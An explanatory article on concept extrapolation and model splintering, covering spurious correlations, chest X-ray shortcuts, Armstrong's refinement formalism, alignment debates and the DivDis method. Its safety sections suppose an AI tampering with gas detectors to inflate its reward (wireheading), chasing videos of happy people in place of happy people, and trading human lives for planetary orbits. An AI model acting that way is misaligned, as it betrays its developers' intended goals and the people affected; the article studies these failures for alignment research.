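# Concept extrapolation: learning several hypotheses that fit the training data and asking humans to choose between them

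## Why one set of labels can fit several concepts

Concept extrapolation is the machine learning problem of extending a concept from the situation in which people defined it to one in which they did not. The term also names a research programme that tries to solve this problem. The usual example is a classifier that sorts photographs of cows from photographs of camels. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a program that classifies by the animal will label them all correctly, and so will a program that classifies only by the ground. The two programs would give different labels to a photograph of a cow in a desert.

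The labelled photographs are the source data. The target data are unlabelled photographs from the new situation in which people will use the classifier, including deserts. A hypothesis is any function from photographs to labels, and each is a possible interpretation of the concept behind the labels. The problem is underspecified when several hypotheses fit the source data but differ on the target data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains this term by comparison with a system of equations that has more unknowns than equations. Such a system has many solutions, and the equations give no reason to prefer one of them.

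The link between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on people's expectations rather than on the photographs. If the same pictures had come from a survey of land use, with the labels standing for pasture and desert, the animal would be the spurious feature. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, similarly argue that shape is the right feature for recognising birds, while colour or texture may be right for traffic signs or medical images.

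In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the example, only *most* cows stand in pastures, say 80% of them in one country's photographs and 90% in another's. This is an incomplete spurious correlation. The source data contain some cows on other ground, and a training method can give those cows extra weight, or use the fact that the share of green backgrounds varies between countries while the shape of a cow does not. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, observe that most earlier work on spurious correlations relies on such labelled exceptions. Under a complete spurious correlation, the background predicts the label perfectly in every country's source data, so a method that looks for exceptions or variation cannot find any.

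### What ordinary training does with a tie

Most classifiers come out of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or ordinary training. The developer fits a single model by minimising its average error on the source data,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a penalty for a bad prediction. The animal classifier and the background classifier can both bring this average down to about zero. ERM nevertheless returns one model, so something other than the labels has to break the tie. That something is inductive bias, which covers whatever makes a learner prefer some hypotheses over others that fit equally well, such as the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the random starting weights.

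The best-studied case is simplicity bias, the preference for simple functions. Several researchers think it is why neural networks can generalise at all, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it can also make networks ignore other predictive features. They built 50,000 training images, each with a handwritten digit stacked on a small photograph. In one class a zero always came with a car, and in the other a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. To find out which half the trained networks used, they shuffled one half at random across the images and left the other in place. Shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs made essentially no difference. Training several networks separately and combining them did not help, because each one relied on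 the digits.

A more recent paper, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), reports finding networks for the same task that do use the photographs, using a different method to identify what a network has learned. So neural networks could have learned to interpret the labels as cars versus trucks, but ordinary training didn't produce that result.

Simplicity alone doesn't determine which feature a network uses. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarises later work in which the choice depends jointly on how reliably a feature predicts the training labels and how easily the network can extract it from the input. When two features are completely correlated, they are equally reliable, so ease of extraction decides, and a patch of green is easier to extract than the outline of a cow. The training algorithm matters too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026)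 compared stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm, with a newer one called Muon on images of digits that also carried a misleading pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because its bias favoured the digit, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because gradient descent's bias then favoured the pixel.

D'Amour and colleagues describe the outcome as arbitrary. They took production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changed only things like the random seed, and found that models with equal scores on held-out data behaved differently under stress tests. This seems to conflict with the digit experiment, in which networks settled on the same half every time. Plausibly, the outcome is the same in every run when the candidates differ greatly in simplicity, and chance decides when they are closer. The result does not depend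 on what the labelers intended in either case.

### The training-consistent set

Take all the hypotheses that a learner could represent, and keep those whose error on the source distribution is at or near zero. What remains is the training-consistent set. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, write it as

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_S(f)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

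Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of available functions, such as all those a given network can compute with some setting of its weights. $\mathcal{L}_S(f)$ is the risk of $f$, its expected error on the source distribution, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Other authors call much the same set a Rashomon set. With $\varepsilon=0$ and a complete correlation, the animal classifier and the background classifier both belong to the set. A slightly larger tolerance also admits classifiers that make a few errors. If one photograph in a thousand shows an animal against the wrong background, the background classifier has an error rate of 0.001 and is a member at $\varepsilon=0.001$. The distinction between complete and incomplete correlation is therefore less sharp in practice than in theory.

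The definition refers to the source *distribution*, the process that produces the photographs, rather than to the particular photographs collected, so collecting more of them cannot rule out a training-consistent hypothesis. If a hypothesis misclassifies a share $e$ of source photographs, the chance that it gets $n$ independent photographs all right is $(1-e)^n$. For $e=0.01$ and $n=1000$, that is about one in 23,000, so more data is very good at eliminating hypotheses that fit the first few photographs by luck. For the background classifier, $e=0$, so the chance is 1 for any $n$. Extra source data can therefore narrow the hypotheses that fit the sample towards the training-consistent set, but cannot narrow that set itself.

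A held-out validation set from the same source can't be used to tell the hypotheses apart either. Lee and colleagues note that any two of these hypotheses give nearly identical predictions on source examples, whether or not the model has trained on those examples. D'Amour and colleagues describe this as a lack of "positivity", a term from causal inference, which here means that the cases that would distinguish the hypotheses have no chance of appearing.

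One might still hope that a large enough dataset would nudge the learner itself towards the better concept. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a theory in which this does happen, and the theory also shows when it cannot. They model a learner as a compressor that picks the hypothesis $p$ with the smallest total cost

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p).$$

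$L(p)$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the hypothesis, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of bits per label that the hypothesis wastes by predicting imperfectly. A simple shortcut has a low $L$. If the robust concept predicts the source labels better, it has a lower $D$, and it overtakes the shortcut once

$$N>\frac{L_{\text{robust}}-L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}}-D_{\text{robust}}}.$$

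In an invented example, the animal concept takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the background concept. If encoding each label takes 0.01 more bits with the background concept than with the animal concept, the learner switches to the animal concept at a million photographs. If the difference is 0.0001 bits, it switches at a hundred million. If the animal and background are completely correlated, the difference is zero and it never switches. Marty and colleagues work through the case in which the robust concept predicts better, so the result for complete correlation is an inference from their formula. Treating a neural network as an ideal compressor is also a simplification, but it was fairly accurate in their own test, where networks trained on coloured digits switched features in the order the theory predicted.

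Data of a different kind does shrink the set of hypotheses that fit. Teney and colleagues list several kinds, including data from multiple environments and counterfactual examples, which are pairs that differ only in the feature that matters. A labelled picture of a cow in a desert would be enough. They call the difference between the information a dataset provides and what the task requires the "underspecification gap", and they argue that scaling up data and architectures will not close it.

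### The drain in the chest X-ray

The best-known case from practice concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. An X-ray with a drain is therefore quite likely to show a pneumothorax that doctors have already treated.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a standard network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. He then labelled the test set for drains, and the team measured performance separately on the two groups. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case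 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall figure matched the published one, but the network did worst on the cases without a drain, which matter most because an untreated collapsed lung can kill and a treated one is usually benign.

Later models may still have this problem. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on X-rays and radiologists' reports, and five of them did better on images with drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on top of one of the six and measured a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. But some of their drain labels were generated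 automatically, and when they checked five images by eye, three that were labelled as drain-free contained a drain, so the smaller gap is weak evidence of improvement.

This example has limits. A difference in AUC suggests that a model relies on drains but doesn't prove it, since untreated collapses may also be smaller and harder to see. More importantly, only 80% of the positive test cases had a drain, so a classifier that detected only drains would miss a fifth of the positives and would not belong to the training-consistent set for any small $\varepsilon$. Lee and colleagues use the drain as a motivating example of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues instead classify medical markers of this sort under "structural" failure, in which the marker carries real extra information about the label and the model with the best source score *ought* to use it. Their classification seems more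 accurate. The X-rays still show that, in a system built for real use, a label written for one concept can reward a model for tracking another, and that the headline score will not reveal this; finding it took a radiologist who knew what the drains were for.

### Learning several hypotheses, then asking

Because the labels fit both the animal and the background, the proposed method learns several hypotheses instead of one. They all fit the source data but give different answers on some of the unlabelled target data. For the cows and camels, the method should produce one classifier for animals and another for backgrounds, which disagree about the cow in the desert. A person then chooses between the hypotheses, usually by labelling a few of the images on which they disagree. In this example, labelling one image of a cow in the desert is enough to rule out the background classifier.

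Lee and colleagues call the steps "diversify" and "disambiguate". Daniels and colleagues define concept extrapolation more strictly, as reproducing the desired concept on the target data using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Their group includes Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, the two researchers most closely associated with the wider programme. They accept that a complete correlation leaves the task underspecified, and treat the set of candidates as an intermediate goal from which a small number of target labels can pick the right one.

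Concept extrapolation can work only if the intended hypothesis is among those the method learns. In the cows and camels example, the two candidates are easy to name because the example was built around them. The set of hypotheses that fit real training data is vast. It may include classifiers for humps, coat colour and sky colour, and a great many that match nothing a person would recognise. Teney and colleagues found that real image datasets seem to support many more than two predictive features. A method that returns two hypotheses, or twenty, has only sampled this set, and more human labels can't select a concept that the sample left out.

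The person's answer also has to settle which concept was meant. A cow in the desert is easy to label, because people agreed about what counts as a cow long before anyone trained a classifier. Other concepts are less clear outside the cases in which people learned to use them, and someone asked to extend such a concept to a strange new case may have no settled view. One objection, which can be called the relocation objection, is that asking such a person only moves an arbitrary choice from the machine to the person.

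## What model splintering and concept extrapolation mean

Doctors used to define death as the heart stopping. This worked for a long time because a stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain, and was the easiest of the three to check. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be out of bed the next day. In *Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) imagine a police AI that still uses the old definition and arrests transplant surgeons for causing deaths. Doctors now generally go by brain death, and they would have to revise the definition again if someone learned to rebuild brains.

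Armstrong and Gorman treat the failures of the cow classifier and the old definition of death as the same kind of failure. The classifier fails because cows always appeared with grass in its training photographs, and the definition failed because medicine separated features that had always occurred together.

### Four definitions

At first they called the whole subject "model splintering". Armstrong and Gorman later split it into four notions:

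- Model splintering happens when features and concepts that used to be valid "break down when transitioning to another world-model". A world-model is a person's or a system's picture of what the world contains and how it behaves.
- Value splintering, or reward splintering, happens when model splintering makes a value function, reward function, goal or preference invalid.
- Concept extrapolation means "extrapolating a feature or concept from one world-model to another".
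- Value extrapolation means concept extrapolation where the concept is a goal, a preference, a value, a reward function or something similar.

On this definition, a goal breaks only when the concepts in it break, so value splintering always involves model splintering. Model splintering can also happen on its own, since many concepts can break without anyone's goals depending on them. Concept extrapolation is the repair for model splintering, and value extrapolation is the same repair applied to a goal.

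Armstrong and Gorman give the example of an AI that is rewarded for lowering the concentration of a gas in the atmosphere, as measured by detectors spread over the Earth. The readings normally match the real concentration, but if the AI tampers with the detectors, the two differ and the reward has splintered. This is a case of wireheading, in which a system takes control of the channel that delivers its reward. Armstrong and Gorman accept both the description that the concept of "measured concentration" broke and the description that the concept is fine but its correlation with the real concentration broke. They accept both because they think most words stand for collections of correlated features rather than anything more fundamental.

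Model splintering happens to people too. In the slides for his talk *"Generalised" models*, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Such a person could hold strong, compatible preferences until Yugoslavia broke up, and would then have had to work out which of them mattered.

A reader of Armstrong and Gorman's post asked how model splintering differs from underspecification, and what it would mean for a model as a whole to fail to generalise if its features still generalise. One possible answer is that underspecification describes a fixed situation, while splintering describes a change. The cow photographs are underspecified from the start, but the concept "cow" splinters when the classifier encounters cows in deserts and the ambiguity begins to matter.

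### Models, refinements and rewards

In 2020 Armstrong proposed a formal version of these ideas. He treats almost any description of the world as a model with three parts,

$$M=\{\mathcal{F},\mathcal{E},Q\}.$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is a set of features, each with a name and a set of possible values, such as "temperature" and the positive numbers. $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of environments in which the model is valid, where an environment is one combination of feature values. $Q$ is a probability distribution over environments. Its conditional probabilities $Q(E_1\mid E_2)$, for sets of environments $E_1$ and $E_2$, let one predict some facts from others.

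In the ideal gas law, for example, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, the environments are ordinary conditions, and $Q$ determines any one feature from the other three. *Technical model refinement formalism*, a companion post with the full definitions, notes that the features have no meaning on their own. Temperature and the frequency of light are both just sets of positive numbers, and most of what distinguishes them comes from the relations in $Q$.

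Armstrong wanted to describe the step from one imperfect model to the next, rather than the approach to a perfect model. He contrasts this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of what it observes. When the evidence moves from classical to quantum physics, AIXI shifts probability from some programs to others, as it does after any observation. Nothing in the calculation shows that its goals may no longer make sense.

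A second model $M^*=\{\mathcal{F}^*,\mathcal{E}^*,Q^*\}$ is a *refinement* of $M$ if it covers the same environments and is at least as good. Formally, there is a subset $\mathcal{E}^*_0$ of the new environments and a map $q$ from it onto $\mathcal{E}$, which sends each new environment to the old one it corresponds to. Translating the new model's predictions back into old terms gives

$$Q^*_0(E_1\mid E_2)=Q^*\big(q^{-1}(E_1)\mid q^{-1}(E_2)\big),$$

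where $q^{-1}(E_1)$ is the set of new environments that correspond to $E_1$. These predictions must be at least as good as those of $Q$, by some mix of accuracy and simplicity that Armstrong leaves open. The van der Waals equations, for example, refine the ideal gas law by adding a feature, the volume taken up by a mole of the gas's molecules. What the old model called a litre of gas could now be a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen, and $q$ forgets the difference.

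Now suppose someone has stated a reward $R$ in the old features. A *refactoring* of $R$ is a reward $R^*$ on the new environments that agrees with it wherever the models overlap:

$$R^*(e^*)=R(q(e^*))\quad\text{for every } e^*\in\mathcal{E}^*_0.$$

The condition doesn't constrain $R^*$ outside $\mathcal{E}^*_0$, so there are usually many refactorings. Armstrong therefore looks for *natural* ones, roughly those that are simple to define. The reward carries over if it has exactly one natural refactoring. If it has none, or several that disagree, the refinement splinters it. His fuller version requires only an approximate match, so a reward can splinter to different degrees.

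Refactorings agree on $\mathcal{E}^*_0$ and can differ outside it, much as members of the training-consistent set can differ on the target data.

### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong's worked example uses two kinds of object, bleggs and rubes, taken from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Bleggs are blue, furry and egg-shaped, contain vanadium and glow in the dark. Rubes are red, smooth and cube-shaped, contain palladium and don't glow. The old model has only colour and texture as features, and the reward is the number of red objects. A refined model adds shape and glow.

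Counting the red objects is a refactoring of this reward, and so is counting the smooth ones, the cubes or the dark (non-glowing) ones. Any mixture

$$\alpha R_{\text{red}}+\beta R_{\text{smooth}}+\gamma R_{\text{cube}}+\delta R_{\text{dark}},\qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma+\delta=1,$$

also works, because a rube has all four features and a blegg has none. The weights can even be negative. One of Armstrong's examples is $R_{\text{cube}}+0.5R_{\text{smooth}}+0.5R_{\text{dark}}-R_{\text{red}}$, which gets the colour backwards and still counts every rube as one and every blegg as zero.

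While the features stay together, these rewards always match and nothing has splintered. Adding features doesn't necessarily splinter the reward. If the new model distinguishes red from reddish-purple, and all the reddish-purple objects are rubes, the reward carries over. It splinters when an object appears that mixes the features, as in the last two rows.

| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Count cubes | Count dark | Armstrong's mixture |
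|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rube with fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red, dark, furry egg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

The furry egg is from Armstrong's slides, where it contains vanadium and has a question mark next to it.

During training, the system may have had no information about the metal inside the objects. Every rube in training contained palladium, so "contains palladium" was a possible meaning of the label. Suppose the system later learns to detect metals and encounters many rubes that contain vanadium. By checking for such disagreements between possible meanings, a system could detect that it has left the conditions of its training, even when neither it nor its trainers had identified the changed feature at the time.

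The check has to start from the training model, though, because a series of small updates can hide an ambiguity that a direct comparison would reveal. Suppose a system first extends "count the red objects" from the training set to the whole world, using colour as its only feature, and then learns about shape. Each step has one natural refactoring, so the system ends up counting red objects with no sign of a problem. If it had gone back to the training set with both features, it would have found that the reward might equally have been for cubes.

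The restriction to "natural" rewards matters because without it, every reward would splinter whenever anything new appeared. For example, a reward could count every red object except one rube that is identical to the others but was not in the training set. This is a valid refactoring, but it disagrees with counting red objects. However, simplicity is not always a reliable guide to what people want. One reader imagined a factory that keeps a single rube in a display case for visitors, where a sorting robot should make an exception for that one rube.

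Armstrong's slides give a later version, which replaces the map $q$ with a relation $r$ that can link environments in either direction. It requires that

$$Q_0(E_0)\le Q_1(r(E_0))\quad\text{and}\quad Q_1(E_1)\le Q_0(r^{-1}(E_1)).$$

In a refinement, where each new environment corresponds to one old one, the two conditions together force equality. The probability of a litre of gas must equal the total probability of a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and all the other possibilities. The slides also acknowledge that the features fit poorly into the mathematics, that the formalism doesn't cover improvements to $Q$, and that the transitions between models, which it was meant to describe, are "not so easy to understand". Armstrong has said he doesn't know whether the formalism is useful except as a thinking tool. He built it to make sure that even the strangest change of model could be written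 down in one language. Someone has to supply the features and a standard of naturalness before it can express a splintering.

### From a repainted car to a new physics

Machine learning researchers already study distribution shift, in which a system receives data unlike its training data. In the simplest case, only the inputs change, as with a car in a colour that never appeared in training, which is still a car. The other extreme is a change of ontology, meaning a change in the kinds of things the world contains, such as the replacement of Newtonian physics by relativity.

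Splintering differs from both because it depends on what happens to the concept rather than on the size of the change. Going from the ideal gas law to a model of bouncing atoms is a large change of ontology, but if there is only one type of atom, the old law still holds as a statistical summary. Red eggs are a small change that involves no new kind of feature, but they splinter the rube reward.

One commenter on Armstrong's original post suggested reserving "splintering" for cases where a learning system revises its own features. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs is out of distribution when shown a white cat, but its own model has not changed, so this case would not count. Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered if the same remedies might work for both problems. The answer was that they are prevented differently, the first by controlling or monitoring the environment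 and the second by changing how the system learns. That seems right, although the difference matters less to a programme concerned mainly with what to do after a concept has broken down.

Franklin and colleagues use the term broadly. They hold that every concept splinters except those with a mathematical definition, that splintering occurs "ubiquitously", and that this is why models get worse after deployment. They also call continual retraining on new data essential to concept extrapolation. This does not fit well with the stricter definition from Daniels and colleagues, which allows no labelled target data, because if the new data come with labels, people have already done the extrapolating.

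In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong said that all these cases lie on one continuum, from the repainted car to changes of ontology, and that he wants a single framework for all of them. The repainted car has one trivial extrapolation, but in extreme changes of ontology it may be quite unclear what to do.

Filan asked whether we would learn much about extending a concept like legal equality by solving the problem for pictures of happy and sad faces, or whether each application would need new ideas. Armstrong said that this was a practical question, and that if he knew the answer he would already have a decent theory. He offered one insight from the image work. Suppose every training image shows either two zeros stacked together or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit could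 also be used to classify the image, so there are hundreds of possible features. The unlabelled images narrow these down. If they show a zero above a one, the useful split is top against bottom, but if they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, a different split is useful. This idea could plausibly apply well beyond images, but it isn't evidence that one method will cover both faces and legal equality.

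Filan's harder question was about the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that grows longer almost every day. If someone has always wanted a high bank balance, their behavior so far fits both the obvious extrapolation, that they will keep wanting one, and the extrapolation that they will want a low balance once the blockchain reaches a certain length. If cases like this count as splintering, then concepts splinter constantly.

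Armstrong agreed that they do, but said that the space of *acceptable* extrapolations stays small. A preference that was about to reverse should have left some trace in the person's behaviour. Human values don't generally flip for no reason, and people would say, if asked, that they don't want theirs to. Filan kept asking how to program this. Armstrong suggested scoring each extrapolation on several criteria, including simplicity, agreement with what people say about how their values should develop, and an explicit penalty for random reversals. He compared the problem to induction, where nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past but everyone assumes it will.

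The comparison is fair, since the blockchain preference is another form of the reward that skips one rube. The drawback is that Armstrong's criteria for excluding that preference are themselves an inductive bias, like the one that produces the background classifier in ordinary training. Here, though, people would choose the bias deliberately, with human values in mind, instead of inheriting it from a network's architecture.

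### The system trained on videos of happy humans

Armstrong's main safety argument starts from the worry that an AI's abilities may generalise more easily than its goals. He describes a gain in ability as a change, usually an improvement, in the system's world-model. If the world-model improves but the goal is still defined in the old model's terms, the system gets better at pursuing a goal that no longer means what it used to.

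Suppose developers want a system to make people happy, so they train it on videos of happy people, with lower rewards for videos of sad people. The rewards also fit the goal of producing videos of happy people, and a very powerful system with that goal might fill the universe with such videos. Armstrong concedes that the video goal fits the data better, since the rewards were attached to videos. But he argues that a system with a good world-model would have little trouble coming up with the intended goal, because the videos show actual people, and it is far easier to fit the rewards to their moods than to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He told Filan that he believes this strongly but has not proved it.

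If he is right, a system that generates several candidate goals should include the intended one among the first few. Armstrong thinks most of the battle is won at that point. Someone could simply tell the system which goal was meant, though he regards asking a human as a stopgap for today's systems. The system could also pursue a cautious mixture of the two, for instance by maximising

$$\log R_{\text{people}}+\log R_{\text{videos}}.$$

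Adding the logarithms of the rewards makes the system divide its resources between people and videos. Say it spends a share $x$ on people and $1-x$ on videos, and each unit of resources yields $k$ times as much reward when spent on videos. If it maximised the plain sum $x+k(1-x)$ with $k>1$, it would spend everything on videos. The logarithmic version, $\log x+\log(1-x)+\log k$, is highest at $x=\tfrac12$ whatever the value of $k$, so the universe gets many videos and many happy people. This works only for goals that can be achieved together. It fails when one candidate goal is to bring about exactly what another is to prevent, as Filan pointed out with the bank balance, and Armstrong called it a placeholder rather than a full method.

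Choosing happy people over videos of them doesn't fully specify the goal, because "happy" can splinter as well. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes happiness as a label for a bundle of features, including a sense of well-being, certain brain chemicals, genuine smiles and saying "I am happy" in surveys. Today these mostly occur together, in biological beings with a continuous identity, but a powerful AI could easily produce some of them without the others. Everyone can tell a happy person from a video of one, but people may have no settled answer about what counts as happiness when only some of these features are present.

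### Is it necessary, and almost sufficient?

Armstrong has claimed that concept extrapolation is necessary for aligning AI and almost sufficient. The argument for necessity is aimed at people who hope to first learn how to make a powerful AI do *anything* safely and then give it human values. Yudkowsky's test for the first step is to have an AI put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate without destroying the world.

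Armstrong replies that the first stage already needs the second. An AI with that much power can't avoid affecting the world, so it has to keep its effects from being large or dangerous, and "large" and "dangerous" have no meaning apart from what people care about. Suppose its work slightly unbalances the Earth and will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets in a billion years. Killing everyone alive would move far less mass, so an AI that judged impact in physical terms might accept the deaths to correct the orbits. The AI needs a good grasp of human values to make such trade-offs well, including in situations unlike any it trained on, if only so that it can avoid those situations.

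Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the conclusion was much weaker than it sounded. He argued that any superintelligent system will know something about human values, and that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already knew a lot, but that it doesn't follow that developers must build in all of them. The AI could behave like a well-motivated assistant, who explains the options to the person in charge and asks. Armstrong had raised the case of an AI whose actions will decide which of two new AI designs gets deployed, when either would take the world into unknown territory. Shah answered that the AI should again ask, and if the person's reply depends on how the question is worded, it should ask how they would like to be asked.

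Wei Dai, another participant, described cases where asking might not be enough. A friend might send you a new moral argument when your AI can't tell whether a hostile AI has manipulated the friend, or someone might threaten to create vast simulated suffering unless you hand over your resources. Shah replied that in most such cases the AI knows what you want and things go wrong for some other reason, so the cases don't show that the AI needs to know more of your values. He partly agreed about threats, since a person who is unsure what they care about is easier to threaten.

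Steven Byrnes, also a safety researcher, described an AI that takes only actions it confidently recognises as acceptable and otherwise does nothing. He thought it could learn what people find uncontroversial from a large number of YouTube videos, and that more complicated norms would take more videos but wouldn't make it any harder to motivate the AI to follow them. Armstrong first replied that such an AI would need to learn so much about human preferences that little would remain to be done. He then accepted that the question was whether a genuinely low-impact AI is possible. Another commenter doubted that hand-written tests of acceptability would work, because an AI searching for plans that pass them would find terrible plans that do.

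Shah and Byrnes seem right that an AI could be safe without extending all human values to every possible future. But a weaker version of Armstrong's claim still holds despite their objections, because Byrnes's cautious AI has to recognise "acceptable" and "unknown territory" in situations nobody has labelled. To do that, it must extend at least those two concepts, or notice when it can't. Byrnes said that much of his proposal came from reading Armstrong on splintering.

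Franklin and colleagues also argue that safe AI requires concept extrapolation, because training data will never be sufficient. But they define concept extrapolation as extending a concept *safely*, which makes this conclusion unsurprising.

The case for "almost sufficient" is weaker. Armstrong described it as his personal feeling that skill at handling splintering, plus some basic information about human values, should be enough. Commenters named several problems this would leave open, including ordinary bugs, how to combine different people's preferences, and the possibility that training produces a system with goals of its own, regardless of the reward the developers specified. Another reader asked what happens after an advanced AI detects that two of its concepts have diverged. An image classifier can show someone the disputed pictures, but an AI whose concepts no human understands has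 nothing comparable to show. If it has to work out for itself how to put the question to humans, its developers are trusting the motivation they wanted to check.

Armstrong was more guarded with Filan. He knew of no theory showing that extending human values to radically new situations must work or that it must fail. He thought it could be done, and that how difficult it would be was "far more an experimental question than it is a theoretical one".

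## Training hypotheses to disagree: DivDis and D-BAT

For an ordinary neural network, the training-consistent set is infinite. Changing one weight slightly usually gives a new function that still labels every source photograph correctly, and most such changes make no difference that anyone cares about. A method that looks for several hypotheses therefore needs a rule for which differences count. Lee and colleagues get one from the unlabelled target data. They treat two hypotheses $f$ and $g$ as the same if they give the same label to every image in the target set $\mathcal{D}$:

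$$f\sim_{\mathcal{D}} g \quad\text{if}\quad f(x)=g(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in\mathcal{D}.$$

This rule sorts the training-consistent set into equivalence classes, where hypotheses in the same class give every target image the same label. With two possible labels and $n$ target images, there are at most $2^n$ classes, which is about $10^{30}$ for 100 images. The rule makes two hypotheses easy to compare, because a computer only has to check their labels on the target images instead of on every possible photograph, which would be infeasible.

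The choice of target images also determines which concepts a method can separate. If every cow in the target set stands on grass and every camel on sand, the animal classifier and the background classifier will agree on every target image, and no training on those images can separate them. Lee and colleagues assume that the source and target data contain the same kinds of image in different proportions. For example, cows on sand might make up none of the source photographs and a quarter of the target photographs.

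Two research groups turned this idea into training methods at about the same time. Both methods keep the usual loss on the source data and add a term that rewards hypotheses for differing on the target data, but the groups define "differing" in different ways.

### The DivDis loss

DivDis (Diversify and Disambiguate), a method by Lee and colleagues, uses one neural network with several heads. The network's body, called the backbone, turns an image into a list of numbers that describe its features. Each head is a separate final layer that turns those numbers into label probabilities, and so represents one hypothesis. DivDis trains the backbone and heads together, so pushing the heads to differ also affects which features the network extracts.

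In the diversify stage, training minimises

$$\sum_i\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_i)+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i)\Big]+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j}\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j),$$

where $f_i$ is the hypothesis of head $i$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights that the developer chooses.

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}$ is the cross-entropy on the source data. For each labelled photograph, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability the head assigns to the correct label. Training keeps this loss low for every head, so all of them stay in or near the training-consistent set.

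$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data. It measures how much knowing one head's label for an image helps in guessing the other's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}.$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of target images to which head $i$ gives label $a$ and head $j$ gives label $b$, while $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ are the shares for each head on its own. If the heads are statistically independent, $p(a,b)$ equals $p_i(a)\,p_j(b)$ for every pair of labels, so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero; otherwise the sum is positive. Since heads output probabilities rather than hard labels, the program estimates $p(a,b)$ by multiplying the two heads' probabilities for each image and averaging the products over a batch.

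$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is a regulariser on the proportions of labels that each head predicts. Without it, a head could label the source photographs correctly and call every target image a cow. A constant answer carries no information about anything, so its mutual information with any other head is zero. The regulariser penalises this by comparing the head's label proportions on the target data, $p(\hat{y}_i)$, with proportions $p(y)$ that the developer supplies:

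$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of proportions match and grows as they differ more. If the developer expects half cows and half camels, a head that calls everything a cow gets a penalty of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Developers can usually take $p(y)$ from the source labels. Lee and colleagues treat the regulariser as optional and found that the results did not depend much on the exact proportions.

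The loss still allows a degenerate solution, in which a head is confident on source photographs but gives every target image a 50% chance of being a cow. Its predictions have the right average proportions and zero mutual information with any other head's, so it satisfies both target terms without distinguishing between target images. Daniels and colleagues make the related criticism that nothing in the DivDis loss rewards confident predictions.

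Lee and colleagues tested the loss on points in a square, where they could see what each head had learned. The source points lay in the upper left quarter, with one label, and the lower right quarter, with the other, so a classifier could use either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate. The target points covered the whole square. For roughly the first hundred training steps, the two heads learned almost the same boundary, and their mutual information rose while the source loss fell. Then the mutual information fell, and the heads separated until each depended on a different coordinate. In a harder version, noise in the horizontal coordinate meant that the intended boundary no longer fitted the source data perfectly, but one of the heads still learned that boundary, which ordinary training would have been unlikely to learn.

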